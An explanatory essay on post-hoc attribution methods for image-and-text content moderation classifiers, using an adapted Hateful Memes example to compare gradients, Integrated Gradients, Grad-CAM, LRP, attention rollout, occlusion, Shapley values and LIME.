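# Post-hoc attribution for image and text content classifiers, and the explanations their users need

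## Content classifiers that read images and text, and what explaining one means

A content classifier is a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule, such as one against hate speech or graphic violence. Social media companies use classifiers because their users upload far more than people could review. Some classifiers handle a single modality, either images or text, and others take a picture and its caption together. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, so their scores come without reasons.

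A post-hoc explanation tries to give the reason for a model's output. It is computed after training, for a model that was not built to explain itself. One widely used kind is an attribution, which gives each part of an input (a region of pixels, a word, or the whole image or text) a number for its share in the model's score. A saliency map displays those numbers over the post as a heatmap or as highlighted words. Such maps are easy to make and read, but it is much harder to establish that they accurately reflect how the model works, and harder still when the meaning of a post depends on its picture and words together.

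### One post, from upload to decision

A post might pair a photo of a skunk with the caption "Love the way our immigrant neighbours smell today". Separately, these are a wildlife picture and an odd compliment, but together they liken immigrants to a foul-smelling animal. The post is adapted from an example in Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020). *The Hateful Memes Challenge* uses a caption that is merely mean, "love the way you smell today", to avoid printing real hate speech. Its definition of hate speech covers attacks on people for characteristics that include immigration status, and it counts comparisons with animals as attacks, so the adapted post meets the definition.

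A classifier first converts the post into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image encoder produces either one vector for the whole photo or one for each region where it detects an object. A text encoder produces vectors for the caption's tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The classifier then has to combine the image and text streams. In late fusion, it scores the image and the caption separately and averages the two scores. In early fusion, the vectors for regions and words enter a single network together, so the representation of "smell" can change when the image shows a skunk. An intermediate design encodes the image and text separately, joins the two resulting vectors, and passes them to a small scoring network.

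Under plain averaging, the skunk in the example post adds the same amount to the score whatever the caption says. The classifier can flag the post only by giving somewhat higher scores to skunk photos and to captions about immigrants in general. It may then flag a post that pairs a skunk photo with a notice that immigrant families are welcome at the school fair. Early fusion allows the score to depend on the combination of photo and caption, though training may not produce that result.

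The platform decides separately what to do with the score. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is hate speech and a different system, its "enforcement technology", that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A platform might remove everything above 0.95, queue everything from 0.6 to 0.95 for a person and leave the rest alone. If it lowers the removal threshold to 0.9, it removes some posts it would previously have queued, although the posts and their scores are the same. An attribution cannot explain that change, because it divides up the score and the threshold is not part of the score.

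Some removals do not depend on a new judgement of the content, because Meta also acts on new posts that match, or nearly match, something it has already found to violate its rules. The useful explanation of a match is the earlier post, not a heatmap. Matching is difficult because a small edit can change what a post means. Meta gives the example of an image with a misleading health headline. A screenshot of the image should match the original, but a near-identical version should not match if two changed words make the headline accurate.

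### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues, then at Facebook, built their dataset around cases like the skunk post. They started with more than a million images from public US social media groups and filtered these down to 162,000 memes, then to roughly 46,000 candidates that had English text and met other criteria, such as containing no slurs. They excluded memes with slurs because a slur makes a meme hateful through its text alone. Annotators rebuilt the memes on stock photographs from Getty Images, keeping only those for which they found a photograph that preserved the meaning. Other annotators then rated the results for hatefulness.

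For the hateful memes, the annotators then looked for "a minimum replacement image or replacement text that flips the label" to harmless, which the paper calls a benign confounder. The example post becomes friendly if roses replace the skunk, and it becomes a remark about skunks if the photo stays and the caption changes to "skunks have a very particular smell". Each swap is a counterfactual edit, a small change to the input that ought to change the decision. A classifier that ignores the photo must give the skunk and rose versions the same score, so it will get one of them wrong.

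The dataset holds 10,000 memes. In the test portion, 40 per cent are hateful only when the image and text are combined, 10 per cent are hateful through one modality alone (almost always the text), 20 per cent are harmless versions of hateful memes with a new caption, 20 per cent are harmless versions with a new image, and 10 per cent are unrelated harmless memes. Half are therefore hateful, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A classifier that uses only one modality can still do better than guessing. But a caption-only classifier that flagged every hateful meme would also flag the harmless versions in which only the image had changed, so it could not exceed 80 per cent accuracy.

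Kiela and colleagues measured 62.8 per cent accuracy for a text-only model and about 52 to 53 per cent for image-only models. Averaging an image score and a text score gave 63.2 per cent, hardly better than text alone. The best early-fusion model reached 69.5 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent for trained human annotators. Early-fusion models generally did better, as the design predicts, but one, which used coarse image features, only equalled the text-only result.

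The confounders may also have introduced a new cue. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes were made harmless by replacing their captions with descriptions of the image. A model could learn that descriptive captions are safe. This would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model combines the image and text as a person would.

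*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that worry. It tested vision-language models, which generate text and accept images as well as text. To use one as a classifier, a developer prompts it with the post and a question, and reads the label from the first token it generates. The team made 500 base memes covering 25 rhetorical devices, then produced ten versions of each that differed only in the community under attack. Models that did well on older datasets fell to near-random performance on these memes. In the summary comparison, prompting alone gave a macro-F1 (an average over both classes of a measure that penalises misses and false alarms) of 46 to 47 out of 100, and adding 32 worked examples to the prompt raised it only to between 48 and 50. The open models had roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters and the two general-purpose commercial ones were OpenAI's "mini"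 versions, so the result is little evidence about the largest models of 2026, but it is relevant to the smaller models that a company might choose to run on billions of posts.

### What platforms run in 2026

Large language models have moved into moderation quickly. According to a Meta report that the public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted in May 2025, these models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas and were screening out posts that Meta was highly confident broke no rule. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years, each after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside reviewing firms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies these systems as built on large language models. In one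 of Meta's examples, as in the skunk post, the evidence lies in a combination of features. A system detected a fake sporting goods shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, though neither the logo nor the prices would prove anything alone.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people decide on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement, and says users can still appeal removals. But according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta aims for them to replace nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

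How well this works is disputed. Meta says its systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people while finding 10 per cent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be right, because Meta's figures are averages from its own tests, and an average can improve while results for satire or a smaller language get worse.

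Meta's best-known error figure, from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. That could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Because the figure is a share of everything posted rather than everything removed, it does not show how likely any given removal is to be a mistake.

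TikTok does report removals separately, though its figures are for videos. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, about 87 per cent of them through automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to TechArena (2026). The resulting notices can describe only automated action. In May 2026 TikTok filed a statement of reasons (the notice that EU law requires a platform to give a user whose content or account it restricts) for a removal under its harassment rule. The entry, in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), gives the rule and records that TikTok used automated measures both to detect the violation and in making the decision.

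Smaller services can use another company's classifier. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. It advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block, and warns that thresholds may need recalibration when it updates the model. Only six categories, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence, support images. Hate and harassment are text only, so on the example post the model would check only the caption for hate, and the caption contains none.

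The same service returns a rudimentary attribution, a list of the input types behind each category's score. OpenAI's guide describes these as the types to which the score "applies", whereas its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes them as the types that "triggered" the category. The two descriptions differ because an image can be eligible for a category without having contributed to the score. The latter document reports accuracy for text only, so a developer cannot judge from it how well the service classifies images. Outside guidance is still to come; the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on the subject on 1 October.

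### What an attribution measures

Suppose a model gives a post probability *p* of being hateful. Many attribution methods divide up the log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), instead of *p* itself. Log-odds are zero at 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but log-odds have no upper or lower limit. With natural logarithms, going from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 0.41, while going from 98 to 99 per cent adds about 0.70. A word that raises a probability near 100 per cent by one percentage point may therefore have more effect on the log-odds than a word that raises a probability near 50 per cent by ten. The same arithmetic works for a language model if one compares the probabilities it assigns to the two labels.

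Each share of the score is also measured against a reference input, or baseline, which is a neutral or altered version of the input. For the skunk photo, it could be a plain grey rectangle or the photo of roses. Using the grey rectangle measures what the photo adds to the score compared with having no photo, while using the roses measures the effect of showing a skunk instead of flowers. Neither choice is wrong, but readers can't properly interpret a heatmap without knowing which one the method used.

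A local explanation describes why the model produced a single output, such as one post's score. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, for example that the word "immigrant" raises the hate score in most captions, whatever the photo. Combining local attributions does not automatically produce a global explanation, because a word can raise the score in one post and lower it in another.

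The most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model used, and plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, gives a medical example. A model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method produces a heatmap over the hazy part of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough". A clinician would find both sensible. But the model may have ignored the X-ray and relied on "cough" alone, because that word often accompanies pneumonia in the training data. The heatmap would then be unfaithful, though just as plausible.

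Part of the trouble is that software commonly scales a heatmap so that its strongest point is bright, even when the image contributed almost nothing. Agarwal concludes that researchers should stop explaining each modality separately. This argument is strong against two maps with unrelated colour scales, but weaker against attributions that measure image and text in the same units, where a negligible image share would appear as a small number.

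### Who asks, and what they have to decide

An editor or fact-checker must decide whether to publish a picture or claim, attach a warning to it or investigate further. A moderator decides whether a flagged post stays up. A user whose post was removed decides whether to appeal and on what grounds. An auditor judges whether the classifier's errors follow a pattern that the company ought to correct, such as dependence on a shortcut or a heavier burden on one community. A regulator determines whether the platform has met its legal duties and, if not, what action to take.

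Editors, moderators and affected users mostly need a local explanation, often within minutes and in terms that require no training in statistics. Auditors and regulators can take months, but a single heatmap is of little use to them because they need evidence across many posts, including posts the classifier missed, which nobody was notified about.

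## Tracing a score back through the network with gradients, relevance and attention

Anyone with a classifier's weights, such as the company that trained it or an auditor with a copy, can trace a score back layer by layer to the pixels or words that contributed to it. A developer who uses a hosted service such as OpenAI's moderation model cannot do this, because the service returns only its outputs.

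### Gradients

Write F(x) for the score, here the log-odds that a post is hateful, and xᵢ for one of the numbers that make up the input. The gradient

∂F/∂xᵢ

is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, also gives the gradient for every input number in a single backward pass. A colour photo has three numbers per pixel, and a common saliency map shows the largest of the three gradients, ignoring their signs.

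Captions need an extra step because a word such as "smell" can't be increased by a small amount. The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient exists only for those numbers. To get one figure per word, software can take the length of the word's gradient vector. It can also multiply each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. This sum can be positive or negative, so it separates words that raise the score from words that lower it.

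That product is called input times gradient, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, and it works on pixels too. In a linear model, F = Σwᵢxᵢ, the gradient is the weight wᵢ, so the products add up to the score, but in a neural network they generally don't.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is input times gradient (2 × 0). Both methods attribute nothing to x, although x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raised f from 0 to 1.

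A content classifier's score can flatten out in the same way. Suppose a caption contains four insults and any two would bring the score to its ceiling. A small change to one of them doesn't change the score, so all four can have gradients near zero. Using log-odds instead of probabilities removes one cause, the bunching of probabilities near 100 per cent, but it doesn't remove ceilings inside the network.

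SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps of photos look like static. It adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad usually gives a cleaner picture, but it only partly helps with saturation. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes about 2 per cent of the copies below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives x a score of about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, the score is about 0.16. The score depends on the noise level the user chose, and both scores are far below the change of 1 that x produced.

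### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. Integrated Gradients takes the average gradient on the straight line between them and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half, so it averages ½. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes (2 − 0) × ½ = 1 to x, which is the whole change in f.

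The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a post's log-odds are 2 and the reference's are −3, the attributions for all the pixels and words add up to 5. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

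Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference for photos and an embedding of all zeros for words. The reference should score near zero and contain no signal of its own. Neither choice is quite neutral. With a black reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black fur of a skunk gets no attribution however much the classifier relies on it. The zero embedding corresponds to no word, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The straight line from the reference to the input also passes through faded photos and scaled-down word embeddings that were probably not in the training data, so the network's gradients there may be poor evidence of how it handles real posts.

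On text, the method has revealed at least one obvious shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. As hoped, it highlighted "how many" in questions that call for a number, but it also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A hate classifier that raised its score because of a place name would be taking a similar shortcut.

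Completeness does not determine how to divide the total. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two signals, one from the photo and one from the caption, as a crude model of a post whose photo and caption are hateful only in combination. Both signals are 0 at the reference, and in the post they are 1 for the photo and 3 for the caption. The photo's signal is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the post, so Integrated Gradients gives the photo the whole score of 1 and the caption nothing. The Shapley value, which averages over both orders of adding the two parts, gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example in abstract form, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

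They had also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of methods. One set requires completeness, zero attribution for any input the model ignores, attributions for a weighted sum of two models that equal the weighted sum of their attributions, and a further condition on symmetry and monotonicity. These proofs are a good reason to prefer the method to an arbitrary formula, but they take the reference as given, and much of the difficulty in practice is in choosing it.

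### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM starts from a layer inside the network. Its designers built it for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector *k* produces a grid Aᵏ that records where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid of Z cells to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

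αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In one common network, the last such layer has a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel photo, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Software stretches this grid into the smooth blobs seen in published heatmaps. In a meme with its caption printed on the photo, one cell may contain both fur and lettering. Grad-CAM also doesn't show evidence against the label. If roses lower the hate score, the map is blank over them, as it is over a wall that doesn't affect the score.

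Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works more like bookkeeping. It starts with the score at the output and passes it back, so that each neuron divides its relevance R among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer. If *j* has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, so the total relevance stays only roughly constant from layer to layer.

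Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can explain identical behaviour in different ways. They give two networks whose outputs agree for every input:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. The rule above assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The difference is a problem for a user who wants to know what a removal depended on, because the answer should not change when engineers rearrange the arithmetic. But an engineer studying how the network reaches its score may want to see the rearrangement.

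The six methods all need the network's weights, but otherwise they ask for different things and produce different outputs.

| Method | Computation | Output | Use on a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Sensitivity of the score to each number; no meaningful total | Length of each token's gradient vector |
| Input times gradient | One backward pass | Signed values; add up to the score in a linear model | Sum over the token's embedding |
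| SmoothGrad | Often dozens of backward passes | A less speckled gradient map | Noise goes into the embeddings |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes and a reference input | Signed values; add up to the change from the reference | Sum over the embedding, starting from zeros |
| Grad-CAM | One backward pass to a chosen layer | Coarse map of positive values | One value per token position in that layer |
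| LRP | One backward pass with a special rule for each type of layer | Signed values; add up roughly to the score | Sum over the token's embedding |

None of these formulas guarantees a faithful map, so researchers test faithfulness separately, for example by scrambling the network's weights to see whether the map changes.

### What attention weights are

Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many recent classifiers, offer another set of numbers that look like an explanation. A transformer can treat patches of a photo as tokens alongside the words of a caption. In each attention layer, tokens gather information from one another. The layer computes three vectors for every token (a query, a key and a value), arranges them in matrices Q, K and V, and combines them:

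A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output = AV

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns each row of A into positive weights that add up to 1. If the row for "smell" has 0.6 under the patch with the skunk, that patch's value vector gets 60 per cent of the weight in the update to "smell". Each layer has several of these matrices, called heads, and a large model has dozens of layers.

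An attention weight of 0.6 on a patch doesn't mean that the patch contributes 0.6 to the score, because its value vector may be close to zero or later layers may not use what it added. In later layers, the vector at the position of "smell" may also hold more information about "immigrant" than about "smell".

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to keep track of this mixing. It averages the heads in each layer and adds the identity matrix, because every token also carries its previous vector forward. It then rescales the rows to add up to 1 and multiplies the resulting matrices Ã across the L layers:

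rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁

Suppose the classification token gives "smell" an attention weight of 0.4 in the second layer, and "smell" gave the skunk patch a weight of 0.5 in the first. That route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the patch's total. Rollout needs the attention matrices but no gradients. It ignores the label, so it produces the same map whether one wants the evidence that the post is hateful or the evidence that it isn't. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) point out in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that positive and negative contributions accumulate when they should cancel.

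### The dispute over attention

Researchers were arguing about attention heatmaps before most of them had moved to transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and keep a running summary as they go. The tasks included rating film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

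"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients. Its gradient measure for a word amounts to the size of input times gradient on the word's embedding. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.37 for long film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Attention also agreed weakly with the effect of deleting each word. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. The paper suggests that the recurrent network may cause the weak agreement, because it mixes information from the whole text into each position before attention weighs the positions.

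Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely moved the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model output 0.01 both times. They argue that if both heatmaps fit the prediction equally well, it is misleading to show a reader the first one as the reason for it. Changing the weights did change the prediction when it depended on a few words, as in notes about patients with diabetes.

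Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the weak correlations but object to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any model would produce them. A film review in the data has 179 words on average, so many different weightings can produce the same single number. They also argue that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one.

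Their first experiment fixed all the attention weights to be equal. The F1 score on the diabetes notes fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention was helping there. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01. Attention hardly mattered on those tasks, so being able to shuffle it there without harm is little evidence about attention elsewhere. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For some kinds of text, the attention weights varied a good deal between these ordinary models, which makes the substitute weights look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to show users attention heatmaps, since retraining alone could change which words are highlighted.

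Wiegreffe and Pinter's most direct test gave fixed word weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights taken from the recurrent model. They also trained complete models that made the original predictions with different attention, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. With weights from these models, the simple network scored only 0.503 on diabetes, and 0.700 on film reviews compared with 0.905 with the original weights. On a second medical task, telling chronic from acute anaemia, the new weights worked as well as the originals.

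So trained attention often holds real information about which words matter for a task. But a moderator or an affected user who sees a heatmap on a flagged post would infer that the model flagged it because of the highlighted words, and Jain and Wallace's results still count against that stronger claim. Both papers tested small networks with one attention layer, so their figures do not apply to today's transformers. The token mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed also happens in transformers, though, and is repeated in every layer.

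*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that developers who want a faithful importance weight for each input word might as well use methods designed for that, such as Integrated Gradients. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon. By 2025, Agarwal was extending the objection to models that combine images and text, where masking a region that gets high attention may not change the prediction.

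### Carrying relevance between caption and photo

Chefer and colleagues keep the attention matrices but use gradients to decide which weights count. For each layer they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A large weight that does nothing for the "hateful" score drops out at this step.

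The method then keeps four running tables of relevance. Rᵗᵗ relates text tokens to text tokens and Rⁱⁱ relates image patches to image patches. Both start as identity matrices, since each token at first contains only itself. Rᵗⁱ records how relevant each patch is to each text token, Rⁱᵗ records the reverse, and both start at zero. Some networks have self-attention, in which caption tokens draw on other caption tokens, and also cross-attention, in which they draw on the photo. After a self-attention layer in the text, the updates are:

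Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRᵗᵗ

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + ĀRᵗⁱ

After a layer in which the text draws on the image, they are:

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ⁱⁱ

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRⁱᵗ

A bar over R means the table has been rescaled to give equal weight to what a token started with and what has been added to it since. The same rules apply to image tokens, with the letters swapped.

On the skunk post, "smell" might draw on the skunk patch in a cross-attention layer. If that raises the hate score, the patch gets a positive entry in the row for "smell". In a later self-attention layer, the verdict token draws on "smell", and the second rule passes the patch's relevance on to it. After the last layer, the verdict token's row in Rᵗᵗ gives a value for each word, and its row in Rᵗⁱ gives one for each patch. Early-fusion networks, which put words and patches into a single sequence, need only one table and the first rule. With either kind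 of network, the method takes one forward and one backward pass.

Chefer and colleagues tested it on 10,000 questions about photos by removing tokens in order of relevance and measuring how often the model still answered correctly. In a network with cross-attention, accuracy held up well after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens, least relevant first, but fell steeply when they removed the most relevant first. Their method clearly beat the others on image tokens, but was about level with an earlier LRP-based method of Chefer's on text and on a network that takes only images as input. The advance is therefore mostly in the cross-attention rules, which earlier methods lacked. The method also avoids LRP's main practical drawback, the need to write custom code for every layer.

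The results are still maps of positive evidence only, and they do not add up to the log-odds.

### Language models that see

A vision-language model produces its answer one token at a time, so each token has its own score to explain. Early tools treated each token like an ordinary classifier's label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that this lets earlier words affect the heatmaps for later ones. When a model describing a table had already written "plate", the heatmap for "fork" also highlighted the plate.

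TAM first makes a map for each token. It multiplies the model's final vector at each image position by the output weights for that token and keeps the positive results. From the map for "fork", it then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for all the words before it, including the user's prompt. Words more closely related to "fork" get more weight in the average, and a least-squares fit sets how much to subtract. Finally, a filter removes isolated bright specks. TAM needs the final vectors and the output weights, but no backward pass or attention weights, which is convenient because some fast attention software does not return attention weights.

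Li and colleagues scored the maps on captioned photos in which people had outlined the objects. A map scored well if it covered the object a noun names and stayed dark for words such as "is" and "the". On a model with two billion parameters, TAM scored 39.1 out of 100 on the combined measure, compared with 30.1 for Grad-CAM, 16.7 for AttnLRP (a version of LRP adapted to attention) and 10.8 for attention rollout. TAM improved on the simple map in all seven models they tried.

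This measures plausibility, as Li and colleagues say. They did not test faithfulness by removing parts of the image, because the model would then write a different text and the results could not be compared. That concern is fair for long captions but applies less to a moderation model whose verdict is a single token, because one can remove a region and measure that token's probability again. Nobody can outline "hateful" in a photo as they can a fork or a plate, so a good score on such objects is weak evidence that maps for moderation verdicts are good.

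The subtraction could even hide evidence that influenced the verdict. If a model first writes that the photo shows a skunk and then concludes that the post is hateful, the skunk may have contributed to that conclusion. TAM would tend to remove it from the map for "hateful" because it already appears in the map for "skunk". Asking for the verdict first avoids some of this, though the prompt's own words still count as context.

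Older methods also have trouble with these models. Agarwal cites an experiment in which Neo and colleagues (2024) removed image tokens to stop vision-language models from identifying objects. Removing the tokens at the object's location often hurt performance more than removing the tokens Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The task favours object tokens, but a method that finds what the model used should have ranked those tokens highest.

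*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other tools. LVLM-Interpret displays attention and relevance between the generated words and patches of the image. This helps a developer explore a model, but the doubts about attention apply here too. EAGLE tests whether a word depends on the image, since a model may produce it mostly from language patterns. It searches for image regions that are sufficient to produce a given word and regions that are necessary for it. Because EAGLE treats the model as a black box, it could in principle work on a hosted model that returns token probabilities, where no other method in this section can be used.

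## Measuring what happens when parts of the input are removed

A developer who can't see inside a classifier can still remove part of a post, submit it again and compare the two scores. This needs no access to weights or gradients, so it works on a hosted moderation service as well as on a company's own model. But every comparison requires another run of the model, and the developer must choose what to put in place of the removed part.

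### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one part of the input, records the change in the score, and restores that part before removing the next. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to photos by sliding a grey square across them. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the top prediction became "tennis ball", because a tennis ball was still in view. In a photo of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the lettering, but the output depended more on the wheel.

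Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words from film reviews and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct label changed. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. They also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the first model's decision, which amounts to a counterfactual edit that only deletes words.

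Occlusion can understate the importance of repeated evidence. In the caption where any two of the four insults are enough to bring the score to its maximum, removing one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion assigns zero to all four. Gradients can also assign zero to all of them.

### "Not stupid"

Words that change each other's effect cause a different problem. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores an empty comment 0, "not" 0, "stupid" 3 and "not stupid" 1. Removing "stupid" from "not stupid" lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives "stupid" an attribution of 1. Removing "not" raises the score from 1 to 3, so "not" gets an attribution of −2. The two attributions add up to −1, although the comment scores 1.

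Each number correctly predicts what would happen if the author deleted that word and kept the other, but the numbers aren't shares of the score. Shapley values are shares because each one is the average of what a word adds when the comment is built up from nothing in every possible order.

| Order | "not" adds | "stupid" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "stupid" first | −2 | 3 | 1 |
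| Average (Shapley value) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

For n parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before *i*. In the caption with four insults, the formula gives each insult a quarter of their joint effect. A part can also be as large as a whole photo or a whole caption.

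*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the values add up to the score, a missing part gets zero, and a part's value never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't determine what "missing" should mean.

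Occlusion is more useful to a user who wants to reword a removed comment, because it shows that deleting "stupid" from "not stupid" lowers the score by 1, whereas the word's Shapley value might suggest a drop of 2. Shapley values are better for an auditor who wants to add up the contribution of insults across thousands of comments, because they sum to the scores.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Shapley values require a score for every subset of parts. That means 4 scores for two words, about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40. LIME and KernelSHAP instead score a sample of subsets and fit a simple formula to the results. LIME came first, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It has four steps:

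1. Divide the post into words or superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and get the model's score for each.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the scores from which parts are present, using no more than a set number of parts.

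The fit minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original post, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps. The model's score is f(z), and the linear formula's prediction is g(z′). The function D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

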